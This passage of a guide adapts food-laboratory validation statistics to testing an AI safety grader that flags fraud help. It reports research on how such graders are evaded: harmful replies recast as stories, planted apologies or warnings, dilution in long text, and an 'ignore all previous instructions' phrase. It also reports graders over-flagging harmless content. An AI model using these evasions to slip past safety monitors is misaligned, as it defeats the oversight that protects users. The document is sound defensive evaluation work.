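*Probability of Identification* (LaBudde and Harnly, 2012) explains how a panel relates to everything it is meant to represent, using tests that check whether a herbal ingredient is the right plant. In its example, the ideal list for one plant covers ten years of harvests from eight places, or 80 samples. The laboratory can obtain only 25 of them, which form the sampling frame, and it tests ten of those, which form the panel.

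If the frame is small, the laboratory should test all of it. Otherwise it should test every variant it considers essential and draw the rest at random. LaBudde and Harnly insist on the random draw because a hand-picked panel permits no statistical inference. The laboratory can report that the test identified ten samples out of ten but should not turn this into a percentage.

With a random draw, the arithmetic is short. Suppose a grader misses a share p of the variants in the frame. The chance that it catches all n variants in the draw is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

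p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a grader catches all 50 variants, the upper bound on its miss rate is 5.8%, because a grader with a higher miss rate would catch all 50 less than one time in twenty. If it raises no false alarms on 30 lookalikes, the upper bound on its false-alarm rate is 9.5%. A single miss among the 50 variants would raise the bound on the miss rate to 9.1%, and getting that bound below 1% would take 299 variants without a miss.

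A hand-picked panel supports neither figure, because the formula assumes that every variant in the frame had the same chance of selection. Developers who choose the variants may favour those that come to mind easily, which are probably the ones they prepared the grader for. Deliberately picking hard cases would bias the result the other way. Food laboratories select strains for diversity and availability, so their panels are usually hand-picked too. Such a panel is still good at exposing failures, but a perfect score on it doesn't estimate how well the grader would perform across the whole frame.

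### A panel for the fraud grader

The company starts by listing the ways in which fraudulent replies differ. Its claim already covers three schemes and two languages. It adds four formats: a message, a phone script, a web page and a list of steps. The tone may be formal, friendly, narrative or cautious (opening with a warning). A reply may contain finished text, a template with blanks, or instructions for writing the text. This gives 3 × 2 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 288 combinations. If the company can obtain convincing examples of 240 of them, it uses those 240 as its sampling frame and draws 50 at random. It also tests a few variants it considers essential, such as a scam its users have already reported, and lists those results separately.

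Having all three reviewers independently agree that a reply gives usable help is the closest equivalent to identifying a strain. The company should also record which model or person wrote the reply. Replies that the chatbot produced in real use are better than invented ones, for the same reason that laboratories prefer strains from food. Borderline replies, which mix harmless and harmful content, belong in a separate test of how much harmful content a reply must contain before the grader flags it.

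The lookalikes need their own sampling frame. It should include fraud-prevention advice, news reports, fiction about swindlers, genuine rental listings, and refusals that repeat the user's request. Many of them should be full of words like "password" and "urgent transfer", in line with the laboratories' worst-case rule. A news report that reprints a complete scam message is a difficult case because a reader could copy the message and send it, so the reviewers have to decide whether it counts as a lookalike.

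Graders also have something like a measuring principle. A small classifier learns from labelled examples, while a general model is supposed to follow a written definition. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges and found them about as accurate without a safety definition as with one. The researchers then changed the definition, for example by declaring every mention of self-harm safe and every mention of sexual content unsafe. On a set of prompts in four languages, the judges changed about 5% of their labels when they should have changed more than 15%. The judges changed more than twice as many labels when the definitions stayed the same but the categories were named "1" and "2" instead of "safe" and "unsafe".

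A grader built on a general model may therefore apply the safety policy it learned in training rather than the company's. The fraud panel should include replies on which the two policies are likely to differ, such as a detailed account of how bank scams work that contains nothing a fraudster could use.

Here are seven of the invented results:

| Reply | Reviewers | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| Bank message, Spanish, finished text | Usable help | Flagged |
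| Fake shop, English, list of steps | Usable help | Flagged |
| Rental listing, Spanish, inside a story | Usable help | Missed |
| Advice on recognising false bank messages, English | No usable help | Passed |
| News report on a rental scam, Spanish | No usable help | Passed |
| Short story about a swindler, English | No usable help | Flagged |
| Refusal that repeats the request, Spanish | No usable help | Passed |

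Even if the grader had caught all 50 target variants, the 5.8% bound would apply to its miss rate across variants, each counted once, not across the replies it grades in use. If most fraudulent requests were for Spanish rental listings and the grader was bad at catching those, its miss rate in use could be far higher.

### Following up one failure

LaBudde and Harnly call for extra replicates after an unexpected result, to measure how often the method fails on that variant. For the missed rental listing, the company first runs the same reply ten times. If the grader misses it every time, random variation between runs doesn't explain the miss. The company then collects 20 new replies of the same kind, with different flats and wording. The grader misses nine, or 45%, with a 95% confidence interval from 23% to 68%. The whole interval lies above the company's 15% margin.

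The next step is to change one feature at a time. If the grader misses 8 of 20 English listings inside stories but only 1 of 20 plain Spanish listings, the likely cause is the story, not the language. The company could then rewrite the prompt, but that creates a new judge. It would have to repeat the whole panel on fresh replies, because it adjusted the prompt to the old ones. It could also leave the grader unchanged and send stories to human reviewers. In LaBudde and Harnly's procedure, a variant that still fails goes into the study report as an exception, and reviewers decide whether the method is acceptable with it.

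### Style: the same harm in a different form

Real graders do fail on stories. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four safety graders on 100 replies, half of which had been labelled harmful by a majority of three annotators. Another language model rewrote the replies as bullet points, news and stories. People then labelled the rewritten replies, and their labels matched the original ones in at least 99% of cases for each style, so the rewriting had hardly changed how harmful the replies were. The table gives the number of errors on the 50 harmful and 50 safe replies, both in their original form and as stories.

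| Grader | Misses, original | Misses, stories | False alarms, original | False alarms, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 6 | 18 | 11 | 7 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 | 35 | 5 | 2 |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

Three graders became more lenient with stories, missing more harm but also raising fewer false alarms. LLaMA Guard 3 became slightly stricter. A threshold that suits one style may therefore be wrong for another, and the direction of the error depends on the grader. Bullet points made little difference, so a panel made only of lists would not have revealed the problem. With 50 replies per group, the smaller changes could be due to chance, but the HarmBench grader's 12 extra misses are hard to explain that way. Its developers had validated it on 600 human-labelled samples. Deliberate evasion is a bigger problem, since Eiras and colleagues found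 that an attacker could get every harmful reply past some graders.

The opening of a reply can also mislead a grader. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tested safety evaluators by putting an apology in front of a reply, adding a fake authoritative source, or lengthening the reply without changing its meaning. Models often apologise when they refuse, so an apology usually accompanies a safe reply. Adding the apology shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%, according to *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026).

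Warnings seem to cause a similar error even when nobody plants them. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by AI safety institutes and government offices from several countries. The most common cause of disagreement between the judge and humans was that the judge accepted replies that began with a warning but then gave harmful information. In one example, a user asked about running a DNA test on a named person's hair, and the reply advised consulting a lawyer but also explained what the sample needed. The fraud frame therefore includes replies that begin with a warning.

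### Language

The joint test covered ten languages. Mistral Large and Gemma 2 answered prompts about crime, privacy and intellectual property, as well as jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards. A third model judged the answers, and human annotators then labelled them to check its verdicts. The judge and the humans disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu and 10.6% of the Mandarin. Disagreement was between 6% and 9% for Farsi, French and Korean, and 5% or below for the other four languages.

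These differences do not track how much training text each language has. Japanese has far more than Kiswahili, yet Kiswahili was among the four languages with the least disagreement. The figures also reflect the annotators, since most languages had only a few, and some annotators changed their minds when they saw an answer again. Vij and colleagues ran the experiment only once for most languages. The results are still a good reason to test each language a claim covers, including the widely spoken ones.

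Other judges have done better. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, checked two judges against humans in ten languages. On average, GPT-5 agreed with the humans 93.4% of the time and Qwen-Guard 92.6%. Qwen-Guard's agreement ranged only from 90.6% to 95.6% across languages, so large gaps between languages are not inevitable. Agreement alone does not show whether the remaining errors are misses or false alarms.

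*IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages that is separate from IndicSafeEval, reports a check of 400 safety judgments that found 33 unsafe replies labelled safe and 15 harmless ones labelled unsafe. The missed replies included caste stereotypes and medical misinformation, which a grader trained mostly on English examples might well overlook. The benchmark gives the misses as 8.25% of all 400 judgments, so the miss rate among unsafe replies alone is probably higher.

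For many languages there is little evidence in either direction. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) surveyed 33 papers. Languages with little training text made up at least half of the languages in only eight of them, and six of those eight focused mainly on South Asia.

### Harmless lookalikes

Developers test judges on harmless lookalikes because ordinary harmless text is too easy to classify correctly. These tests go back to benchmarks such as XSTest (2024), a set of harmless prompts that contain alarming language. Developers still use XSTest, for example in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026).

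*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) shows how a test that uses only ordinary harmless inputs can be too easy. The study measured how much more often two text guards, which are safety graders that block what they flag, blocked harmful inputs than harmless ones. With ordinary harmless inputs, the guards looked almost equally good, with gaps of 87 and 80 percentage points. With harmless inputs chosen to be difficult, the gaps fell to 22 and 71 points. The harmful inputs stayed the same, so the false alarm rate rose by 65 points for the first guard and only 9 for the second.

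The errors have recognisable causes. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) found that words such as "bomb" and "Nazi party" could trigger filters even in historical or medical discussions. In *GLiGuard* (2026), a safety classifier sometimes flagged educational questions about sensitive subjects. It also flagged prompts that began with "ignore all previous instructions", whatever came next. Some of its apparent false alarms were debatable, because the classifier could reasonably flag content that the benchmark had labelled safe. A laboratory validating a *Salmonella* test would have the same problem if one of its supposed non-targets were actually *Salmonella*.

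*Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) comes closest to the fraud grader's task. Under one of its criteria, content was unsafe only if it gave actionable details of a harmful procedure, but some models blocked requests that merely mentioned one. A fraud grader that made the same mistake would block much of the advice that helps people avoid scams.

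A grader can reduce its false alarms by flagging less, so the company has to report both panels at the same threshold. *Iris Content Guard* (2026), which compares its developer's own grader with others, set each grader's threshold to flag at most 5% of the safe items. The developer's grader then caught 93.2% of harmful responses, and the next best caught 65.7%. A GLM model with the second-highest F1 score, a common measure that combines misses and false alarms, caught only 48.3%. The comparison set these thresholds on the same items it used for the results, and a threshold fixed beforehand might produce more false alarms on new text.

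The grader in a jailbreak benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons also had a high false alarm rate. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) used several models together as a grader. On human-labelled replies, it passed 16.4% of those that broke the rules and flagged 37.9% of those that did not. This was the best balance among the combinations they tried, and they tuned it to keep misses low. They attribute the errors partly to unusual output, such as encoded text and stories, which people also find harder to judge.

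These error rates cannot hold for the benchmark. A grader that flags 37.9% of safe replies and 83.6% of unsafe ones would flag at least 37.9% of any collection, even one with no unsafe replies. But the benchmark's reported unsafe rates were only 18.65% for replies under attack and 11.08% for replies to ordinary prompts. The grader must have raised far fewer false alarms there, perhaps because the benchmark contained more plain refusals. The company can use error rates from a difficult panel to compare graders and find weaknesses, but should not use them to correct scores from other material.

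### Public items, shared sources and new frauds

A grader can also score misleadingly well on a panel that was in its training data. Public test sets are easy to copy into training data, and Eiras and colleagues warn that three of their four graders were released after the data they used and may have been trained on it or on something very similar. Laboratory panels don't have this problem, because publishing a bacterium's name doesn't make it easier to detect.

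*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten safety graders on public prompts and on 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 91.0% accuracy to 33.8%, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points. Young suggests that training on the public prompts may explain the drops. That is plausible, but the new prompts also differed in kind, as many presented a harmful request as research or business, and 135 of the 145 were prompts that a grader should refuse. The study also graded requests rather than replies. In a cleaner test, the new items would be written to the same specification as the public ones, so that only their novelty differed. For the fraud grader, the company should keep its panel private and replace items it has used to improve the grader's prompt.

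A large panel can have little variety if its items share a source. The MLCommons team's 859 labelled replies came from only 15 original prompts, combined with ten attacks and 12 models. Suppose the fraud company makes 50 replies from five prompts, and the grader's success depends entirely on the prompt. The panel then contains only five independent tests, and the upper bound after a clean result is 45% instead of 5.8%. Real cases lie between these extremes.

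The model that writes the replies can matter as much as the prompt. Maple and colleagues found that their human labels seemed to vary more with the answering model than with the annotator, and they plan to use more models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four graders with 6,642 human labels on replies from four models. On a balanced subset, the graders did only slightly better than chance on average. The HarmBench grader was right 45% of the time on one model's replies to plain harmful requests and 58% of the time on another's. The study labelled only replies that an earlier grader, StrongREJECT, had flagged, which removed most of the obvious refusals. The results therefore apply to difficult cases, but they still show that a grader's accuracy can depend on the answering model.

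STWG describes the simple precaution of using a different target strain in each type of food. The company can likewise take its fraud replies from several chatbots and several human writers, and avoid having one model write all the stories. Otherwise it could mistake a problem caused by that model's habits for the judge's weakness with stories in general.

No panel can cover frauds that nobody has invented yet. Bacteria also change, but people can invent a new scam or code word in an afternoon. Alloula and colleagues tested judges on 194 English prompts that used slang or referred to events from after July 2024, around when the judges' training data ended. A short explanation of the new term raised the judges' F1 score by 0.06 on average, which is useful, but someone has to notice the term and explain it first.

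Food testing has had a milder version of this problem. AOAC used to approve a *Salmonella* test for "all foods" on the basis of about 26 foods, and some approved methods later proved ineffective on foods outside their studies. STWG suggested telling users that a test had been shown to work only in certain circumstances, asking them to report errors, and issuing warnings when they did. The company could do the same for its grader by putting a date on its sampling frame and adding each new scheme that its reviewers or users find.

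## Finding how much harmful content a judge needs before it detects it

Inclusivity and exclusivity panels contain clear cases, but in real use a judge may grade text whose harmful part is incomplete or takes up only a few lines among thousands of harmless ones. Food laboratories have a similar problem with lightly contaminated samples, so they test a kit at several contamination levels and record the share of positive results at each, called the probability of detection (POD). POD usually rises from near 0% to near 100% as contamination increases, and the level at which it reaches 50% is called the LOD50.

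### Why laboratories want some negative results

If two methods both detect the target in every sample, comparing them can't show which is more sensitive. *Multi-Laboratory Validation of a Loop-Mediated Isothermal Amplification Method for Screening Salmonella* (Ge, Domesle and colleagues, 2019) compared a rapid DNA test with FDA's culture method on dry dog food. At about three organisms per 25-gram portion, each method detected *Salmonella* in all of its samples. At about 0.65 organisms per portion, the DNA test gave confirmed positive results on 48 of 94 samples and the culture method on 58 of 98. That difference of 8 percentage points could be due to chance, but the higher level could not have revealed any difference.

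Laboratories therefore aim for a contamination level at which roughly 25% to 75% of the samples test positive. AOAC International's *DLWG Executive Summary* (2006) recommends working near the 50% point, because the curve is steepest there. Near 100% the curve flattens, and a large change in contamination hardly changes the number of positive results.

ISO asks for at least two levels at which between 20% and 80% of results are positive, but a trial can easily miss that range. ISO's *Reproducibility of the level of detection (LOD) of binary methods* (2023) describes a trial in which 18 laboratories each tested corn products for gluten ten times at each of four concentrations. Only 2 of the 180 tests were positive at 0.88 milligrams per kilogram, but 177 were positive at the next concentration, 2.42 milligrams per kilogram. Almost all of the rise in the detection rate fell between these two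 levels, so the trial could locate it only roughly.

### The one-hit model

The usual formula for the curve comes from the way bacteria spread through food. Suppose a laboratory mixes them evenly into minced beef, so that a portion contains d cells on average. Chance decides how many cells each portion gets, and some portions get none. The number per portion follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of how often independent random events occur. If the method detects each cell with probability a, the number of detected cells also follows a Poisson distribution, with a mean of a × d. The chance of detecting no cell is then exp(−a × d). One detected cell is enough for a positive result, so:

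POD(d) = 1 − exp(−a × d)

Setting POD to one half gives the level of detection:

LOD50 = ln 2 / a ≈ 0.69 / a

When portions contain one cell on average, 37% of them contain none, so even a perfect method (a = 1) gives a positive result on only 63%.

*Efficient estimation of the limit of detection* (Uhlig and Gowik, 2017) includes a worked example in which the new method has an LOD50 of 1.13 and the reference method 0.88. Dividing the first by the second gives a relative level of detection (RLOD) of 1.28, so the new method needs 28% more contamination for it to be detected half the time. The limit of 1.5 that certificate No. 055 had to meet applies to paired studies, and ISO allows 2.5 for unpaired ones.

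If a laboratory tests both methods at the same level, it can calculate the RLOD without knowing exactly what that level was, because d cancels out:

RLOD = ln(1 − POD of the reference) / ln(1 − POD of the alternative)

For the dog food, this gives an RLOD of about 1.25. The cancellation is useful because test results can be used to estimate only the product of a and d, as IJzerman-Boon and van den Heuvel show in *Validation of qualitative microbiological test methods*. A laboratory that finds few positives cannot tell from them whether the method is weak or the sample contained fewer bacteria than planned.

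### A small trial of the fraud grader

Suppose the company also wants to use its fraud grader on transcripts of whole conversations, which its written claim doesn't yet cover. It takes 20 harmless transcripts of equal length and puts one harmful passage in each. The reviewers have already agreed that each passage gives usable help with fraud when read alone. The human panel reads the full transcripts without knowing where the passages are, and flags 10 of the 20. The grader flags 7.

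For the panel, a = −ln(1 − 0.50) = 0.693, and the LOD50 is 1.00 passage per transcript. For the grader, a = −ln(1 − 0.35) = 0.431, and the LOD50 is 1.61. The RLOD is therefore 1.61. The grader fails because this exceeds 1.5, the paired limit, which applies because the panel and the grader read the same transcripts.

If the one-hit model holds, the same values of a predict what would happen with more passages:

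| Passages per transcript | Panel flags | Grader flags |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 35% |
| 2 | 75% | 58% |
| 4 | 94% | 82% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 97% |

With eight passages per transcript, the company would probably see 20 flags from the panel and 19 or 20 from the grader, and might conclude that they were equally good.

But 20 transcripts settle very little. A 95% interval for the RLOD can be calculated on the logarithmic scale, where each method adds a variance of

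POD / (n × (1 − POD) × a²)

with n standing for the number of transcripts. This comes to 0.104 for the panel and 0.145 for the grader. The standard error is the square root of their sum, 0.50, and the interval runs from 0.60 to 4.28. The grader might need less harmful content than the panel, or four times as much. This calculation treats the two sets of results as independent. If the panel and the grader tend to miss the same transcripts, the interval is narrower.

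Food studies of this size are just as imprecise. Jaroenporn, Supawasit and colleagues (2022) tested a DNA method for three bacteria on raw duck, with 20 samples at the low level, in *In-House Validation of Multiplex PCR for Simultaneous Detection*. For *Salmonella*, the DNA method and the reference method each detected 11 of 20, giving an RLOD of 1.0 with an interval from 0.45 to 2.24. For *Listeria*, the RLOD was 1.17 and the interval reached 3.13. The researchers counted the *Listeria* result as a pass because they compared the estimate, not the upper end of the interval, with the unpaired limit of 2.5.

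A pass mark applied to such an uncertain estimate will often give the wrong answer. If the grader and panel each had a true POD of 50% and their results were independent, the estimate would still exceed 1.5 in about one trial in five. The company could instead require the whole interval to lie below 1.5, but it would then need about 100 transcripts even if the grader and panel each flagged exactly half of them.

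Running the grader on thousands of transcripts is cheap, but it removes only part of the uncertainty. With unlimited data on the grader and 20 transcripts for the panel, the interval would still run from 0.86 to 3.03. To narrow it further, the company has to pay for the panel to read more transcripts.

### What to use as the dose

A laboratory counts cells, but text has no obvious unit. The simplest choice is to count harmful passages, as in the trial above, though this works only if the passages are similar. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025) found that models recognised explicit abuse more consistently than implicit abuse, so one open threat and one veiled threat are not the same dose. The company should choose passages of similar length and directness, or draw a separate curve for each kind.

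In long transcripts, the share of the text that is harmful may matter more than the amount. A 100-word harmful passage makes up 10% of a 1,000-word transcript but only 1% of a 10,000-word one. To find out whether a low harmful share or the transcript's length causes the judge to miss harmful content, the company has to vary share and length separately.

Completeness is closer to what the fraud grader should measure, which is whether someone could act on the reply. A fake rental listing might need an advert, an excuse for why nobody can view the flat, and a request for a deposit. The dose would be the number of these parts in the reply. But an advert alone is harmless, while an excuse and a request for money might be most of what a swindler needs, so two replies with the same count could differ a lot in harm.

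Severity is the hardest to use. A scale from "minor" to "catastrophic" puts harms in order, but the step from level 1 to level 2 need not equal the step from 2 to 3, so dividing one LOD50 by another would give a meaningless number. People and models may also disagree on the order. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025), both rated the same 64 items containing errors. When the text came with an image, people's ratings of colour errors and age errors differed by 20 points, while GPT-4o's differed by only 2, which could be chance. The company can still report the grader's POD at each severity level, as long as it does not turn the results into an RLOD.

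### When the company places the passages itself

The Poisson argument depends on the number of cells in a portion varying by chance. In the company's trial, every transcript contains exactly one passage, so a perfect reader would flag all 20 transcripts rather than 63% of them. The value a is therefore no longer the probability of detecting a single passage, and it can exceed 1.

The one-hit formula may still apply. If a reader finds each passage with probability q, and finding one doesn't affect the chance of finding another, the POD for k passages is 1 − (1 − q)^k. This is the one-hit curve with a = −ln(1 − q). No transcript contains 1.61 passages, so the LOD50 of 1.61 is then a point on a fitted curve.

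Independence is a strong assumption for text, though. If the grader can't interpret the slang in one conversation, it may miss every harmful passage there, however many there are, and the curve then levels off below 100%. A grader could also fail to flag one doubtful passage but flag three that form a pattern, which would make the curve steeper than the one-hit model predicts.

The model also assumes that nothing harmless ever tests positive, and ISO says it should be used only if false positives are negligible. For continuous quantities such as the gluten content of food, ISO uses an S-shaped curve related to the logistic function:

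POD(d) = L + (H − L) / (1 + (C / d)^B)

L is the share of positives at zero dose, H is the share at very high doses, B sets the steepness, and C is the dose at which the share is halfway between L and H. With L at 0 and H at 1, the curve is logistic in the logarithm of the dose, and C equals the LOD50. The four-parameter curve suits a dose that varies smoothly, such as the harmful share of a transcript, and a grader that produces both false positives and false negatives. The company should report L alongside every LOD50, because flagging more of everything lowers a grader's LOD50.

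Estimating four unknowns requires results at several doses, and even then the curve may fit badly. LaBudde and Harnly fitted a simple logistic curve to results from a hypothetical test of plant material. The test identified 1, 7, 27 and 60 out of 60 samples at four increasing shares of the right material. It made no errors at the highest share, but the fitted curve put its success rate there at only 94%, with an interval so wide that the test failed a requirement it had clearly met. LaBudde and Harnly recommend using the observed proportions to decide whether a test passes. A fitted curve is still useful for showing roughly where detection begins.

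### How dilution and length affect real graders

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) came closest to measuring a full curve. They hid harmful prompts and replies from 17 benchmarks in Wikipedia text and varied the total length from about 250 to 32,000 words. Across 13 text guards, two of them at their stricter setting, average detection fell from 76% at the shortest length to 25% at the longest.

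To separate dilution from length, they also filled the whole text with copies of the harmful item. Detection then fell only from 85% to 68%, so most of the original drop came from dilution. Consistent with this, guards caught 84% of harmful replies that made up at least half of the text, but only 34% of those that made up less than 0.5%.

The guards differed widely, which the averages don't show. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard still caught 69% of the harmful items at 32,000 words, while WildGuard fell from 86% to almost nothing. About 40% of WildGuard's outputs at that length contained no readable label, and the study counted them as errors, so a different parsing rule could have changed WildGuard's result.

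The surrounding text also affected detection, much as the type of food affects a laboratory test. Chen and colleagues replaced the English Wikipedia text with other material and retested six of the guards. The table gives the average percentage of harmful items detected.

| Surrounding text | 250 words | 500 words | 2,000 words | 8,000 words | 32,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 68.7 | 59.3 | 44.0 | 30.3 | 27.3 |
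| Program code | 83.7 | 77.0 | 66.0 | 57.0 | 49.0 |
| Chinese Wikipedia | 71.7 | 63.7 | 51.0 | 44.3 | 38.7 |

Detection fell below 50% somewhere between 500 and 2,000 words in conversations, but only near 32,000 words in code. A level of detection measured in code would therefore be far too optimistic for the company's transcripts.

The study is less informative about false alarms because the researchers removed every Wikipedia passage that any of several guards had flagged before they built the texts. This kept harmful passages out of the filler, but it also removed the harmless passages most likely to trigger a guard.

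Splitting a long text into short segments, and flagging the whole text if any segment is flagged, restores much of the lost detection. On the English test set, this raised the six guards' average F1 score from 65 to 82, with the segment length chosen to suit each text. But each extra segment adds another chance of a false alarm. In Ghorbanpour and Fraser's study, Llama-3 labelled single comments from a public toxicity dataset, and its published precision implies that it flagged about 30% of the harmless ones. If these errors were independent, the same rule would flag practically every harmless thread of 20 comments. If the company adopts segments, it has to measure the false alarm rate on whole transcripts, with segmentation as part of the judge.

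Ghorbanpour and Fraser also varied length and harmful share together. They gave three small open models numbered lists of sentences, from 600 to 6,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and asked which sentences were harmful. The models found a smaller share of the harmful sentences as the lists grew. Overall accuracy was best when about a quarter of the text was harmful. Identifying the harmful sentences is harder than deciding whether a text contains any harm, so these results don't translate directly into a POD.

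### How the number and severity of errors affect judges

Judges' error counts do not always rise in proportion to the number of errors in a report. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) compared judges' counts with those of experts on reports with 1 to 12 errors. Most combinations of model and prompt overcounted when the experts had found fewer than six errors and undercounted when the experts had found more. A judge that always guessed about six would show the same pattern, so a count that is right on average may be weak evidence of sensitivity. When the researchers deleted more than one finding from a report, every judge undercounted the omissions.

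Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested severity more directly. The study used 193 verified records of tasks, most completed by AI agents, in a simulated patient-record system, along with 416 faulty copies of those records. Each copy had one error, such as a wrong patient, a skipped laboratory check or a dose ten times too high. Fixed rules assigned each error one of four levels of potential harm. Six judges assessed the originals and the copies separately. The main measure was the share of faulty copies flagged minus the share of originals flagged, so a judge could not score well by flagging everything.

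When the judges saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct records and were no better than chance at detecting errors that left the answer unchanged. When they saw the full record, including the data the system returned, they flagged records with these errors at a rate 75 percentage points higher than correct ones. If a judge cannot see the relevant evidence, its POD curve is flat, meaning it is no more likely to detect a large error than a small one.

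With the full record, the difference was 16 points larger for the most severe errors than for the rest. This evidence is limited because there were only 12 such errors, and nine were wrong doses, which most judges caught at any severity. Severity was therefore confounded with type of error. One judge, the medically trained MedGemma, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges missed none.

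The judges had the most trouble with clinical values that the agent had misreported, flagging only 49% of them on average. Ghafouri read 40 explanations for wrong "safe" verdicts and found that in nine of them the judge acknowledged the contradiction but still called the record safe. In those cases the judge had found the error but applied the wrong threshold. The fraud company should ask its grader to quote the suspicious passage, to check whether the grader is missing such passages or noticing them and applying the wrong threshold. A clearer definition might fix a threshold problem but would do little for a passage that the grader never noticed.

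None of these experiments tested judges and human reviewers on the same series of doses. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Ghafouri compared judges with human readers, and the radiology study treated the experts' counts as correct. The results show where judges begin to fail, but not whether people would have failed sooner. A reviewer looking for one harmful paragraph in 32,000 words might also miss it. Calculating an RLOD for an AI judge would require people to read the same diluted texts as the judge, which is probably the most expensive part of the experiment.

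### Two borderline replies

A company that lacks the resources to measure a full curve can test the two points that matter most for its decision. In LaBudde and Harnly's scheme for plant materials, the test's developer specifies the lowest share of the target material that the test must accept and the highest share that it must reject. Between these limits, either answer is acceptable. In their example, American ginseng may contain cheaper Asian ginseng, and the test must accept a mixture that is 98% American and reject one that is 90% American. On simulated mixtures, the test accepted 342 of 344 samples at 98% and rejected 341 of 344 at 90%.

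For the fraud grader, the first material becomes the least harmful reply that it must still flag, such as a finished message asking for a deposit on a nonexistent flat, with only the payment details left blank. The second becomes the most detailed harmless reply that it must still pass, such as an account of how rental swindlers win people's trust, with no wording that a reader could send. As with the written claim, the company has to settle both specifications before it tests the grader.

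LaBudde and Harnly's example plan requires the test to be right at least 90% of the time at each limit, with 95% confidence. The laboratory tests 60 samples at each limit and allows no more than two failures. The confidence figure comes from an approximate formula. Under an exact binomial calculation, a test with a true failure rate of 10% would pass 5.3% of the time, slightly more than the intended 5%. Testing 61 samples would lower this to 4.9%.

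The plan often rejects good graders. A grader that fails on 5% of borderline replies comfortably meets the 90% requirement, but it would pass only about 42% of the time. To pass reliably, a grader needs a failure rate nearer 1%. If the company can accept 15% failures, which is the margin in its written claim, it could use a plan from LaBudde and Harnly that tests 48 samples and allows at most three failures.

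The 60 samples should be 60 different replies written to the same specification. A laboratory can take 60 portions from one well-mixed batch because each portion goes through the whole test separately. Running the grader 60 times on the same reply would measure only how much its answer varies between runs, and a grader with no randomness would flag the reply either 0 or 60 times.

The reviewers should label the same borderline replies independently. If they also fail the plan, the two specifications are too close together for people to distinguish, and the company has to move them further apart before it can expect the grader to do better.

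## Comparing judge and humans on realistic samples

The company chose the replies in its panels and inserted the harmful passages into its transcripts. This material is useful for exposing failures, but it can't show how much the grader's results would differ from the reviewers' in ordinary use. Laboratories face the same limitation, so they also run both methods on samples like those they will test routinely and check whether the difference in results stays within the equivalence margin.

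Suppose the company also wants to use the fraud grader, which it uses to withhold replies, to estimate how often each new version of its chatbot gives usable help with fraud. It tests each version with fraud-related requests. The company draws 400 replies at random from recent tests, and both the panel and the grader label all of them.

| | Grader flags | Grader passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
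| Panel flags | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| Panel passes | 16 | 264 | 280 |
| Total | 124 | 276 | 400 |

The panel marks 30% of the replies as containing usable help, and the grader marks 31%. Whether that is close enough depends on how uncertain the difference is and how large an error the company can accept.

### Why correlation and raw agreement are not enough

A correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, which they can do without being equal. Here are invented severity scores from 0 to 10 for six replies:

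| Reply | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Grader | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 10 |

The correlation is 0.98, but the grader always scores one or two points higher than the panel. If the company withholds replies that score 6 or more, it will withhold two of these replies using the panel's scores and three using the grader's.

*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, therefore reports the average size of its judge's errors alongside the correlation. It also measures pass/fail agreement separately, because a high correlation doesn't guarantee agreement at the pass mark. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, the average score of three judges correlated at 0.80 with the average of three humans for languages with plenty of training text, but the judges' scores were 0.29 points lower on average. The two judges in *When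 Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* gave scores that were on average 23.0 and 9.5 points higher than the human raters' scores. Their correlations with the raters were low, at 0.28 and 0.34, but didn't show the direction or size of that bias.

Correlation can also make a judge look worse than it is. *M-GATE* notes that restricting the comparison to a narrow band of scores lowers the correlation even when judge and humans agree closely. In the 13 medical studies in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* that reported correlations with experts, the correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.94. Some of that range may come from differences in how varied each study's cases were.

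The result also depends on which humans supply the scores, so anyone claiming equivalence has to specify the panel. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) compared one judge with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's correlation was between 0.43 and 0.61 with three experts but only between 0.03 and 0.07 with five crowdworkers. Random noise doesn't explain the gap, because the crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable.

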